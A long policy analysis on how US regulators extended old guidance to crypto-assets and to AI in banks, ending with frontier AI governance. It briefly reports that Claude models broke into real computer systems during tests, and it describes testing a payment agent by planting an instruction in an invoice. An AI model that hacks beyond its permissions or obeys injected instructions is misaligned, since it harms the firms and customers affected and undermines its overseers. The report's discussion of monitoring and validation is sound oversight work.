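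The SEC relied on a 1946 Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* Howey sold strips of Florida orange groves along with contracts to tend the trees and share the proceeds. Although the buyers received land, the court held that they had bought an "investment contract", a type of security. Under the Howey test, a security exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

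In July 2017 the SEC applied this test to The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. In 2016 it had sold tokens for about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. The tokens met every part of the test:

1. **Investment of money:** buyers paid in ether, which had a market value.
2. **Common enterprise:** the fund pooled the ether to pay for projects.
3. **Expectation of profits:** token holders would share in what the projects earned.
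4. **Efforts of others:** the founders chose "curators" who decided which projects could go to a vote, so the holders had little real control.

The SEC (2017) added that "the terminology or technology used" makes no difference, but it did not punish anyone. The DAO's tokens were easy to classify as securities, however, as Davis Polk's *SEC Confirms That Some Initial Coin Offerings Are Illegal Unregistered Securities Offerings* observed. Bitcoin is clearly not a security, because no company has promised buyers to do anything. Most tokens fall somewhere between the two.

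Courts and regulators also disagreed about which crypto-assets were securities. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that Ripple had sold its token as a security to institutions, but not to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Later that month another judge in the same court rejected that distinction. In March 2023 the CFTC had called ether a commodity in one lawsuit, and New York's attorney general had called it a security in another.

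### The OCC's letters

The OCC's own category was the business of banking, and it looked for resemblances to established banking, as it had with derivatives. In July 2020 it decided that national banks could hold customers' cryptographic keys, because this was "a modern form of traditional bank activities" (OCC, 2020). Further letters allowed banks to take deposits that backed stablecoins and to use stablecoins for payments. The agency reasoned that a bank may do electronically whatever it may do by other means.

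The analogy with a safe-deposit box is reasonable but incomplete. A company keeps a register of who owns its shares, so a court can usually restore stolen shares to their owner. Nobody keeps such a register for Bitcoin, and a thief who copies the key can permanently take the coins.

In November 2021, under new leadership, the OCC kept these permissions but told banks to wait for written approval from their supervisors. Its *Interpretive Letter #1179* (2021) cites the agency's letters on derivatives as precedents for requiring good controls. The letter also sorts crypto's risks into familiar classes, with hacking and theft under operational risk.

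In March 2025 the OCC removed the approval step on the grounds that its staff now knew more about crypto (*Interpretive Letter 1183*, 2025). The same day it withdrew from two warnings it had issued with other regulators in 2023 (OCC, *Bank Activities*, 2025). In April the FDIC (2025) and the Federal Reserve withdrew from them too, and the Federal Reserve (2025) stopped asking the banks it supervised to give notice of crypto plans. In July the three agencies published a statement on custody that applied existing principles and created no new expectations, according to the law firm Steptoe.

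Banks had gone from permission to conditional permission and back in under five years, while the statute stayed the same. According to Mondaq, critics complained that the 2021 letter had hindered and sometimes prevented lawful business. Easterbrook would have liked how easily the agency reversed itself. But a bank may need years to build a custody business, and it cannot rely much on a letter that the next chief counsel may withdraw.

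### Terra and FTX

TerraUSD was a stablecoin without ordinary reserves. Its holders could always exchange one for a dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna, which the system created on the spot. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, exchange it for Luna, sell the Luna for a dollar and keep two cents. Their buying would push the price back up.

This worked only while people wanted Luna. When Luna's price was $80, the system created an eightieth of a Luna for each TerraUSD redeemed, but at ten cents it had to create ten. In May 2022 holders rushed to get out of TerraUSD, and the new Luna this created made Luna's price collapse. The two tokens lost about $40 billion of market value within days.

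Runs are among the oldest risks in finance, and officials had broadly anticipated this one. In November 2021 a group of senior regulators, joined by the FDIC and the OCC, warned in a report that holders might run on stablecoins and asked Congress for a law. But they focused on stablecoins with reserves, whereas Terra was vulnerable because its only backing lost value whenever people lost confidence in the stablecoin.

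FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, failed that November for a simpler reason. It had secretly let a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, use customers' money. When customers tried to withdraw it, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

For decades, US law has required brokers to keep customers' property separate from their own, and the CFTC requires the same in futures markets. Neither requirement applied to FTX's main exchange. One small part of the group, the derivatives exchange LedgerX, was registered with the CFTC, and its customers' money was still there after FTX collapsed. This is good evidence that the old rule was sound and that the problem was which firms it covered.

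### Whether cautious guidance protected the banks

The bank regulators responded to FTX's collapse with a joint warning on January 3, 2023, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fed, FDIC, OCC Jointly Warn Banks About Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023). The warning lists risks such as fraud and legal uncertainty over custody. In the accompanying release, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on crypto-asset risks to banking organizations* (2023), the agencies said they would keep to a "careful and cautious approach".

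Supporters of this approach can point out that crypto-assets lost about two-thirds of their total value in the year to November 2022, yet no bank failed from owning them. If the OCC had not added conditions to its 2020 letters, more banks might have issued stablecoins or lent against tokens.

But banks elsewhere also stayed away from crypto. In 2022 the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, surveyed large banks around the world and found that crypto made up about 0.01% of their total exposures at the end of 2021. US guidance can hardly have caused that, so most banks probably avoided crypto for their own reasons.

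Trouble did reach two US banks through their deposits. Silvergate, a small Californian bank, specialised in holding dollars for crypto firms. After FTX failed, these deposits fell from $11.9 billion to $3.8 billion in three months, and Silvergate had to sell bonds at a large loss to cover the withdrawals. On February 23, 2023, the regulators warned that deposits from interconnected crypto firms could leave together. They asked banks to apply existing risk management principles, according to Reg Report's *Statement raises red flags over ‘liquidity risks’ of deposits from crypto-related firms* (2023). Silvergate announced 13 days later that it would close, and it repaid its depositors in full.

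Signature Bank in New York was much larger, with about $110 billion in assets, and about a fifth of its deposits came from crypto firms. On March 10, the day Silicon Valley Bank failed, Signature's customers withdrew about a fifth of its deposits, and state regulators closed it two days later. The FDIC blamed poor management and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits, and said the bank had not understood the danger of depending on the crypto industry. The FDIC expected the failure to cost its insurance fund about $2.5 billion.

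Neither bank was a national bank, so the OCC's approval process did not apply to them. They had also taken ordinary dollar deposits, which were not the main focus of the cautious guidance. That guidance may have worsened the concentration of crypto deposits in a few banks. Mondaq noted in 2023 that crypto firms had long struggled to find banks outside a small group, and that the regulators' concerns could keep crypto business out of the banking system. If fifty banks had each held a few of these deposits, the withdrawals would have done much less damage.

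Losses also spread from banks to crypto. Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, had kept $3.3 billion of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank. USDC fell below 90 cents on March 11 and recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits. The claim that caution kept crypto losses out of the banking system is therefore partly true at best. Caution probably discouraged some risky business, but the important links between banks and crypto were deposits, and the warning about those came too late.

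### Regulation by enforcement

Critics accuse the SEC of "regulation by enforcement", meaning that it sued firms instead of telling them in advance how to comply. Under Gary Gensler, its chair from 2021 to January 2025, the SEC brought more than a hundred crypto cases but wrote no rules on how a token or a crypto exchange should register. Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, asked for such rules in July 2022. The SEC sued it in June 2023 and refused the request that December. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the agency had not adequately explained its refusal.

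The critics have a strong practical argument. The SEC's rules assume that separate firms run the exchange, act as brokers and settle trades, but a crypto exchange usually does all three. To register, a firm would have had to abandon its business or get exemptions that the SEC was not offering.

Defenders reply that separating these jobs benefits investors, and that FTX shows what can happen when they are combined. The Howey test is broad so that promoters cannot escape the law by inventing a new instrument, and firms had known since 2017 that the SEC would apply it to tokens. The SEC won at least in part in most of the cases that judges decided. Some firms that asked for clear rules really wanted lenient ones.

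Even so, lawsuits are a poor substitute for supervision. The SEC began investigating Terra's founder over another product in 2021 but did not sue him until nine months after TerraUSD collapsed. A lawsuit binds only its parties, and an agency's new leaders can drop it, as the SEC did with its Coinbase case in February 2025, a month after Gensler left.

The dispute over Staff Accounting Bulletin 121 concerned a more familiar form of guidance. In March 2022 the SEC's staff advised companies that held crypto for customers to record it on their own balance sheets, as both an asset and a liability. Banks do not record the shares they hold for clients this way. If a bank must keep capital worth 5% of its assets, recording $10 billion of customers' coins on its balance sheet would require another $500 million.

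The staff worried that customers might not get their property back if the custodian failed. They had some reason to worry, because in January 2023 a judge ruled that coins in the interest-bearing accounts of Celsius, a bankrupt crypto lender, belonged to Celsius. But those customers had agreed to transfer ownership, which custody customers do not do. Banks objected that the bulletin drove away the most closely supervised custodians and that the staff had issued it without seeking public comment. The objection is persuasive for banks but much weaker for exchanges like FTX, whose investors would have benefited from a clearer view of what the company owed.

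In October 2023 GAO decided that the bulletin counted as a rule that Congress could overturn. Both houses voted to overturn it in May 2024, but President Biden vetoed the resolution. The SEC withdrew the bulletin in January 2025.

### Japan, New York and the European Union

Japan wrote a dedicated law after the Mt. Gox exchange collapsed. Since April 2017, it has required exchanges to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own. In January 2018, hackers nevertheless took about $530 million in tokens from Coincheck, which was operating while its registration application was pending. Coincheck repaid its customers from its own funds. Japan then required exchanges to keep at least 95% of customers' tokens offline and to hold matching tokens of their own to cover the rest.

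FTX was a better test, because it owned a registered exchange in Japan. Customers of that exchange began withdrawing their money and tokens in February 2023, about three months after the collapse. Most other FTX customers had to wait for the bankruptcy court, which began payments in February 2025 and valued their coins at November 2022 prices, although bitcoin had risen more than fivefold since then. The law protected the Japanese customers' property, though it did not prevent FTX's misconduct.

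New York's BitLicense regulation, adopted in June 2015, requires crypto firms that serve New Yorkers to hold capital, protect customers' assets and report to the state. Several exchanges left the state rather than apply. FTX never obtained a licence, so New Yorkers could not legally use it. But customers of Gemini, a New York trust company that the same regulator supervised, lost access to about $900 million of their tokens in November 2022, when an outside lender to which Gemini had passed them froze withdrawals. They got their tokens back only in 2024, after the state found that Gemini had not checked the lender properly, a familiar failure to supervise an outside firm.

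The European Commission proposed the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in 2020, largely because Facebook planned a global currency. MiCA became law in 2023 but did not apply to stablecoins until June 2024 or to exchanges until that December, too late to prevent the losses of 2022. Stablecoin issuers must hold reserves and redeem their coins at face value, which rules out a design like Terra's, and exchanges must keep customers' assets separate from their own. A licence from one member state is valid in all the others, so the system depends on the least careful regulator. In July 2025 the EU's securities authority found that Malta should have examined one applicant more thoroughly.

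### The GENIUS Act and the unfinished bill

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first US federal statute on stablecoins, on July 18, 2025. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash, Treasury bills or similar assets for every dollar of coins, and publish the contents of their reserves every month. If an issuer fails, holders have first claim on the reserves. The Act takes effect by January 18, 2027.

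Congress also settled some of the old arguments. Under the Act, stablecoins that meet its requirements are neither securities nor commodities, and regulators may not make banks record customers' crypto as a liability, as the SEC's bulletin had. Congress asked only for a study of designs like Terra's.

A second bill, the CLARITY Act, would divide oversight of the rest of the market between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed it in July 2025. On September 15, 2026, a Senate motion to take it up failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed, which NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) called a "stinging defeat". Senator Cynthia Lummis, a supporter, accused Democrats of rejecting protections for customers' funds on exchanges, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Her charge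 goes too far, because the senators voted only on whether to take up the bill. They did not vote separately on those protections or, as EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) explains, on the rules against market manipulation.

Daodu (2026) reported in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* that by mid-November Lummis was arguing that the bill closed a loophole Democrats had raised. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to start again, and the United States will still have no federal equivalent of the Japanese rule that protected FTX's customers.

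### The four dates

The two largest losses of 2022 came from different risks, so each needs its own dates.

| Step | Exchanges that misuse or lose customers' assets | Runs on stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance extended | March 2013: FinCEN guidance | September 2020: OCC letter on stablecoin reserves |
| Risk recognised | January 2018: CFTC says US law provides no comprehensive oversight of cash markets in virtual currency | November 2021: regulators' report on stablecoins |
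| First large loss | February 2014: Mt. Gox; November 2022: FTX | May 2022: Terra |
| Binding rule adopted | None at federal level | July 2025: GENIUS Act |

For exchanges, the recognition lag is almost five years, and the response lag is almost nine years and still growing. For stablecoins, the recognition lag is thirteen months and the response lag is about three years and eight months. The table has no column for Silvergate and Signature because supervisors already had a name for the risk that many depositors leave at once.

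The date for exchanges is the most debatable, because several officials recognised the gap separately. New York did so in July 2014, when it proposed the BitLicense, and using that date would cut the lag to sixteen months. The SEC's chair raised the need for new legislation in February 2018. In October 2022, less than six weeks before FTX failed, the Financial Stability Oversight Council asked Congress to give a regulator authority over cash markets in tokens that are not securities.

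This pattern does not fit the critics' theory that old guidance makes a new risk look familiar. Each agency that claimed part of the crypto market also had to say where its authority ended, and competing claims kept the gaps visible. But recognizing the gaps did not give anyone the power to close them. The SEC and the CFTC could each argue that existing law was nearly sufficient if its own category prevailed, while firms argued for whichever label would burden them least.

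Supporters of extension predicted that firms would fail for old reasons, and they were right about FTX's fraud and largely right about the run on Terra. They also predicted that existing categories would settle most disputes, but after thirteen years those categories have not.

Politics explains the response best, though not in the way Coffee describes. Congress passed the GENIUS Act with the industry's support, not under pressure from an angry public. The industry's political groups had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. The industry also wanted the CLARITY Act, but the Senate blocked it.

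## Bank model risk guidance and AI, 1993 to 2026

US agencies argued for years over which old category fitted crypto-assets, but they agreed early on how to treat AI in banks. They classed a program that scored borrowers or flagged suspicious payments as a model, so the guidance on model risk applied to it. In April 2026 they excluded the newest kinds of AI from that guidance. In November the OCC brought back many of the same ideas in a document written for examiners instead of banks.

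### From trading desks to every model in the bank

The guidance began as a few lines about derivatives in BC-277, a circular the OCC issued in 1993. The OCC told banks that dealt in derivatives to have their risk models "reviewed and validated annually". Someone independent of the trading desk also had to validate the statistical analyses behind the models, before first use and again whenever markets changed significantly. Independence matters because a trader whose model overvalues his positions looks more profitable than he is.

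In 1997 the OCC issued examination guidance on credit scoring models, which use a borrower's record to predict whether they will repay. Its appendix covered legal compliance as well as safety, since a lender that relies on a formula must still obey anti-discrimination laws.

The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) extended the idea to computer models of every kind. The agency had seen several banks seriously harm their profits and reputations by relying on wrong estimates or reading too much into correct ones. Many others had avoided large losses only by luck. The guidance set out three ways to validate a model: an independent review of its logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of its predictions with later events. It also warned that managing risk with unvalidated models was potentially "an unsafe and unsound practice", which is grounds for enforcement action.

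The OCC criticised the misconception, held by many bankers, that they did not need to check a vendor's model because it had "met the market test". Banks that checked anyway often found material errors. The misconception matters again now that banks buy their AI from outside companies.

After the 2008 crisis, in which AIG and others had trusted badly mistaken models, the Federal Reserve and OCC replaced the 2000 bulletin with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. It covered how banks build, use and govern models as well as how they validate them. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". Its main principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's success, for example,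 lacks the right incentive. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. The FDIC adopted the same text in 2017.

So far, the record supports extending old guidance. Over 18 years the agencies applied one idea to derivatives, then to loans, and then to all models, and they rewrote the text as they learned more.

### Machine learning and the first strains

Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following a formula that a person wrote. A machine learning program that scores borrowers still turns data into a number, so it met the 2011 definition of a model. In March 2021 the three bank agencies, with the federal regulators of consumer finance and credit unions, asked the public how financial firms used AI, and listed SR 11-7 among the documents that might apply. In April the bank agencies explained how SR 11-7 applied to systems that look for money laundering. In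 August the OCC published a new handbook on model risk, which advised banks to match their controls to the risk of how an AI tool was used, even if the tool was not a model.

Machine learning made validation harder because it is difficult to explain why a program with thousands of variables refused a loan. But a bank could still compare the program's predictions with which borrowers later defaulted.

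Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, fitted the 2011 definition of a model less well, because a program that drafts a letter to a customer does not produce a quantitative estimate. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy that compared the old and new guidance, described the 2011 text as giving such systems "implicit coverage only". The agencies did say in a footnote to the 2011 guidance that banks should still subject methods outside the definition to a "rigorous control process".

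### The April 2026 exclusion

On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation, but the agencies now ask less of banks. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They dropped the annual review, which began with derivatives in 1993. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose and method and on how often it changes. The agencies also promised that no bank would face criticism for failing to follow the guidance.

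In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. Under the same footnote, each bank chooses controls for the excluded systems, guided by its own risk management practices. In another footnote, the agencies kept the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

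The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the 2021 handbook. In it, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In early December, more than seven months later, there was no sign that they had published it. The request would be their second general one on AI in five years, and the first did not lead to guidance written for AI.

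The agencies had a reasonable argument for the exclusion. They have long warned banks that a model becomes riskier when used for something its designers did not intend, and the same is true of guidance. Applying SR 11-7 to an example makes it easier to judge whether it really fitted so badly.

### Validating an agent that can move money

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay suppliers on behalf of its business customers. The agent runs on a large language model that the bank rents from a vendor. It reads emailed invoices, matches them to orders and sends 20,000 payments a day, averaging $2,000 each. Unknown to the bank, it sends 0.1% of them to the wrong account, which comes to 20 payments, or $40,000, a day.

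Validators first assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design makes sense. They read the documentation, check the reasons for each variable and make small changes to the inputs to see whether the output moves as expected. In a credit scoring model, they can see how much a missed payment lowers the score.

Nobody at the bank or the vendor can identify the part of a language model that chooses which account to pay. The validator can still reword an invoice, or add an instruction to pay someone else, and check that the payment stays the same. In the April guidance the agencies accepted, for the models it covers, that tests of this kind can be more practical than studying the theory. But while a validator can test extreme interest rates, an email can contain anything, so he will test only the tricks he thinks of and may miss ones that a criminal would use.

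In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks that a model in use still has accurate data, that nobody has altered its code without approval and that its results stay close to those of a comparable model. This is harder for an agent that runs on rented software, because the vendor may update the language model at any time. SR 11-7 called for fresh validation after a material change, so a bank whose vendor made such changes monthly would have to validate monthly.

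SR 11-7 also told banks to study overrides, cases where staff overrule a model, because frequent overrides suggest the model is failing. If an agent acts without asking staff, there are no overrides to study. The bank could have staff approve every payment, but at 30 seconds each this would take about 167 hours a day, the work of 21 people. They would probably soon approve almost every payment, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed his 711 warnings.

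If staff checked a random 1% of payments after the event, they would look at 200 a day and find a wrong one about every five days. They would need 15 days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and by then the agent would have sent about 300 payments to the wrong accounts.

**Outcomes analysis.** Finally, the bank compares the model's output with what actually happened. It could run the agent on old invoices whose correct payments it already knows. If the agent handles 99.9% of invoices correctly, its chance of getting all 500 right in a 500-invoice test is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the bank would probably conclude that the agent was faultless.

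To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the bank needs enough cases (n) to bring 0.999^n down to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If each case takes five minutes to check, 2,995 cases take about 250 hours, which a large bank can easily manage. To find an error that happens once in 10,000 payments, the bank would need about 30,000 cases and 2,500 hours. The hours add up if the vendor keeps changing the model, but the old method still works. Supporters of extending the guidance could fairly say that the bank only needs a bigger sample.

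The calculation assumes, however, that errors occur at random and that old invoices resemble new ones. An agent might handle every ordinary invoice correctly and fail whenever a supplier has just changed banks. If the old invoices include no such case, the test will miss the fault however many invoices the bank uses. Some errors are also never discovered, for example when a supplier who is paid twice keeps quiet.

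The larger problem is that the agencies designed validation for estimates. They wrote in 2011 that the purpose of back-testing, which compares past forecasts with results, was "to test the model, not individual forecast values". This makes sense for loans because a lender expects some borrowers to default and sets its prices accordingly. But correct payments elsewhere do not make up for a single $50 million payment to a criminal. The most useful control on the agent is a hard limit on whom it can pay and how much it can send before it stops. Knight Capital lacked such a limit. SR 11-7 lists limits on a model's use among the ways to manage its risk, but only in passing.

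### Whether the exclusion left a gap

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that SR 11-7 suited fixed statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful banks, but objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 gave every model an owner, an independent validator and a standard of performance, but banks often link agents so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input.

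If three agents in a row each make an error 0.1% of the time, and nothing downstream corrects the errors, about 0.3% of payments go wrong. That is 60 payments a day in the example, though each agent looks acceptable when a validator tests it alone. The article also cites a finding by Galileo AI that one compromised agent spoiled 87% of later decisions within four hours. Galileo sells tools for monitoring AI, so the figure is better evidence that errors can cascade than of how often they do.

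Banks may also bear more of any loss. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and vendors often limit their liability to one year's fees.

The writer's argument that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory force whatever its label is weaker. It relies on GAO's conclusion that the guidance counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which GAO later also concluded about the SEC's bulletin on crypto custody. But the Act lets Congress overturn many agency statements that are not legally binding, so GAO's conclusion did not make the guidance binding.

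On the other side, Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must face the risks of generative and agentic AI even if the technology changes too fast for definitive guidance. The agencies' two footnotes support this argument, as does Harker's view that examiners already have the tools. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

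But examiners also need to be able to act on the answers. The bank in the example loses $40,000 a day, or about $10 million over 250 working days. A bank with $100 billion in assets might earn $1 billion a year, so the loss would be about 1% of its earnings, probably too little harm for an examiner to issue an MRA under the 2026 limits. The examiner could argue that the same weakness might let through one enormous payment, but that is hard to show in advance. He could also look for a violation of consumer payment laws, though these customers are businesses. He may be left with a supervisory observation, which the bank is free to ignore. The limits on criticism therefore matter at least as much as the exclusion.

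According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a similar argument in October. She asked regulators to scrap the new limits because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. The state attorneys general whose letter Pape reported had already appealed to Congress in September.

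State bank supervisors acted without waiting for either. Their examiner manual, which Pape described, came out in mid-September, seven weeks before the OCC published its own.

### OCC Bulletin 2026-54

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The US administration has used Super Intelligence, or SI, as its official name for all AI since an executive order that autumn. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which had joined the OCC in April, did not issue this document with it.

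The bulletin introduces a framework of sixteen components, which the OCC wrote for its examiners and, it disclosed, prepared with the help of AI before a person reviewed and approved it. The components cover:

- an AI system's purpose, its risk classification and human control over it;
- governance and model risk;
- data, privacy and legal compliance;
- vendors, resilience and cybersecurity;
- monitoring, testing and documentation;
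- internal audit and reporting.

Most of these are familiar parts of bank supervision, and the component on models is titled "Model Risk Management Extensions". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some principles of model risk management may be useful for generative and agentic AI if banks adapt them. Banks need to do so because these systems change quickly, may respond differently to the same input and often depend on vendors that update them continually. The OCC told examiners how to draw on the model risk guidance for these systems six and a half months after excluding them from it.

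The framework ranks risk better than the old approach did. In 2011 the agencies wrote that model risk rises with a model's complexity, and in April 2026 they left simple rule-based software out of the definition of a model. The OCC now suggests that a bank classify an AI system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight. It notes that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

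The payment agent would therefore rank high. An examiner could ask whether the bank had written down which accounts the agent may pay and which events should make it stop. Another question is whether a person must approve the largest payments, which the OCC calls "human-in-the-loop" control, or only watches and can intervene, which it calls "human-on-the-loop". The examiner could also ask whether the bank monitors rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. These questions suit the agent better than the three steps of validation.

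The framework's weakness is that it sets no expectations. The OCC writes that a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, and that a bank "may" take most of the other steps described. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document, although a bank preparing for an examination will surely read it.

### No separate category for AI

The OCC also wrote that examiners "should not treat SI as a separate and distinct risk category". Banks do not have to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a board is willing to accept) for it. The agency reasoned that AI can create or change risks in the categories banks already use, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. The OCC (1994) similarly said that derivatives carried the same risks banks had always managed.

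There is a good case for the instruction. A payment to the wrong account is an operational loss whether a clerk or a program sent it. If a bank set up a separate department for AI risk, its payments staff might conclude that they were not responsible for the agent's mistakes.

If a bank uses the same language model for payments, fraud checks and customer service, a single fault could appear as an operational loss in one department and a compliance problem in another, and nobody might connect them. In 2011 and again in April 2026, the agencies advised banks to consider model risk in the aggregate, including what happens when several models rely on the same data or methods. The OCC says the November framework does not imply "any requirement to aggregate SI risk", though it may help banks trace how a problem passes from one category to another.

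| | SR 11-7 (2011) | April 2026 guidance | OCC framework (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Banks | Banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | OCC examiners |
| Generative and agentic AI | Covered only by implication | Excluded | Main subject |
| How often to check a system | At least once a year | Depends on the model | Depends on consequences, autonomy and rate of change |
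| Risk added up across systems | Yes | Yes | Not required |

Neither document helps much when several banks rely on the same model. Examiners using the framework look at one bank at a time, as earlier examiners did with swaps, trading programs and cloud contracts.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other regulators kept AI inside their guidance. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, published its principles on model risk as Supervisory Statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The British definition of a model resembles the American one of 2011, except that the output can be qualitative as well as quantitative, so the definition can cover a program that writes text. Each bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for its model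 risk framework. The writer in American Banker asked whether a US bank could name the person accountable for each of its agents, and a British bank could at least start with this manager.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions rewrote its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the new version takes effect in May 2027. It names AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model, and it covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks.

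The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 instead of extending its model guidance. They cover generative AI and AI agents at all kinds of financial firms. Firms would rank each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, which is similar to the OCC's approach a year later. The Singaporean text, though, sets out what the regulator expects of the firms themselves.

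All three texts are guidance, so comparing them does not show whether binding rules would work better. A British bank must still work out for itself how to validate a language model, and would have the same trouble with sample sizes and unusual invoices. But its supervisor can ask how it applied the principles, and the bank cannot reply that they don't cover language models. US banks can, because the American agencies excluded such models from their guidance in April. If the exclusion mattered, US banks should have weaker controls on AI agents than British or Canadian banks, but examination reports are confidential, so outsiders may never be able to compare them.

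### The four dates

An agent's mistakes inside one bank and many banks' reliance on the same model are separate risks with different histories.

| Step | Agent's errors inside one bank | Many banks relying on the same AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance extended | November 2026: OCC framework | November 2026: OCC framework, under vendor risk |
| Risk recognised | None: the OCC places it in existing categories | November 2017: Financial Stability Board report |
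| First large loss | None known | None known |
| Binding rule adopted in the United States | None | None |

The April exclusion does not count as recognition, because the agencies said that their guidance did not cover the technology, not that existing risk classes failed to cover the risk. In November the OCC said that existing classes did cover it.

For shared models, the recognition lag is minus nine years. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2017 that financial firms' dependence on the same outside AI suppliers could create systemically important companies outside the regulatory perimeter. The response lag is nine years and growing, but that overstates the delay, because few banks in 2017 used AI in ways that could have spread trouble. The lag is more than two years if counted from Barr's 2024 warning about firms relying on a handful of models. Europe may respond first if it brings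 AI developers under DORA.

### Which view each step follows

With the April exclusion, the agencies accepted the critics' claim that old guidance can fit a new technology badly, but they did not adopt the critics' remedy of replacing it. They gave the same reason for waiting that Easterbrook gave in 1996 for leaving cyberspace alone, that the technology was changing too fast. The exclusion at least avoided the danger that Cortez and Ford describe, because it made clear to legislators that the model risk guidance had not dealt with AI agents. The attorneys general raised the gap with Congress.

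In its November framework, the OCC returned to extending existing guidance. Supporters of this approach had predicted that the model risk guidance would need only modest changes for each new kind of AI. They were right about machine learning but wrong about agents, since model risk is only one of the framework's sixteen components. The broader prediction that existing supervision could be extended to new kinds of AI held up better, because the other components also come mostly from existing supervision. Critics will worry that Congress will see less reason to act because the OCC has made AI agents look familiar.

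Politics probably influenced both steps. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance, and in the framework the OCC cites the executive order on Super Intelligence and supports banks' "reasonable adoption" of the technology. Neither fact shows that the OCC would have written a stricter document under another president. SR 11-7 stayed in place through three administrations before being replaced.

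No publicly known loss at a bank has yet tested either step. If an agent causes one, investigators should check whether the bank had the limits and monitoring that the OCC describes, and whether an examiner had noticed the weakness and recorded it only as an observation.

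## What the record implies for governing frontier AI

No bank has publicly reported a large loss from an AI agent, but some AI developers have had incidents. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed test incidents. AI developers are outside every bank regulator's jurisdiction, and no federal agency examines them the way the OCC examines banks. The government has instead asked them to copy the internal controls of a supervised firm.

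### What the White House Accord borrows

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the companies should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), and keep it from hacking into other systems.
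2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

Bankers would recognize some approaches to governing frontier AI. In BC-277, the OCC asked derivatives dealers to have an independent risk unit and directors who set limits. In 1991, Congress required outside auditors to report on banks' internal controls, and in 2002 it created a similar requirement for public companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the government's AI task force, led the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

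But the Accord adopts auditing without the institutions that support it in finance. Financial auditors work to published standards, and a regulator has inspected them since 2002. AI auditors have no such standards or regulator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both articles come from firms that sell such assessments and would gain from rules, but their concern is reasonable when the company under review chooses and pays its auditor.

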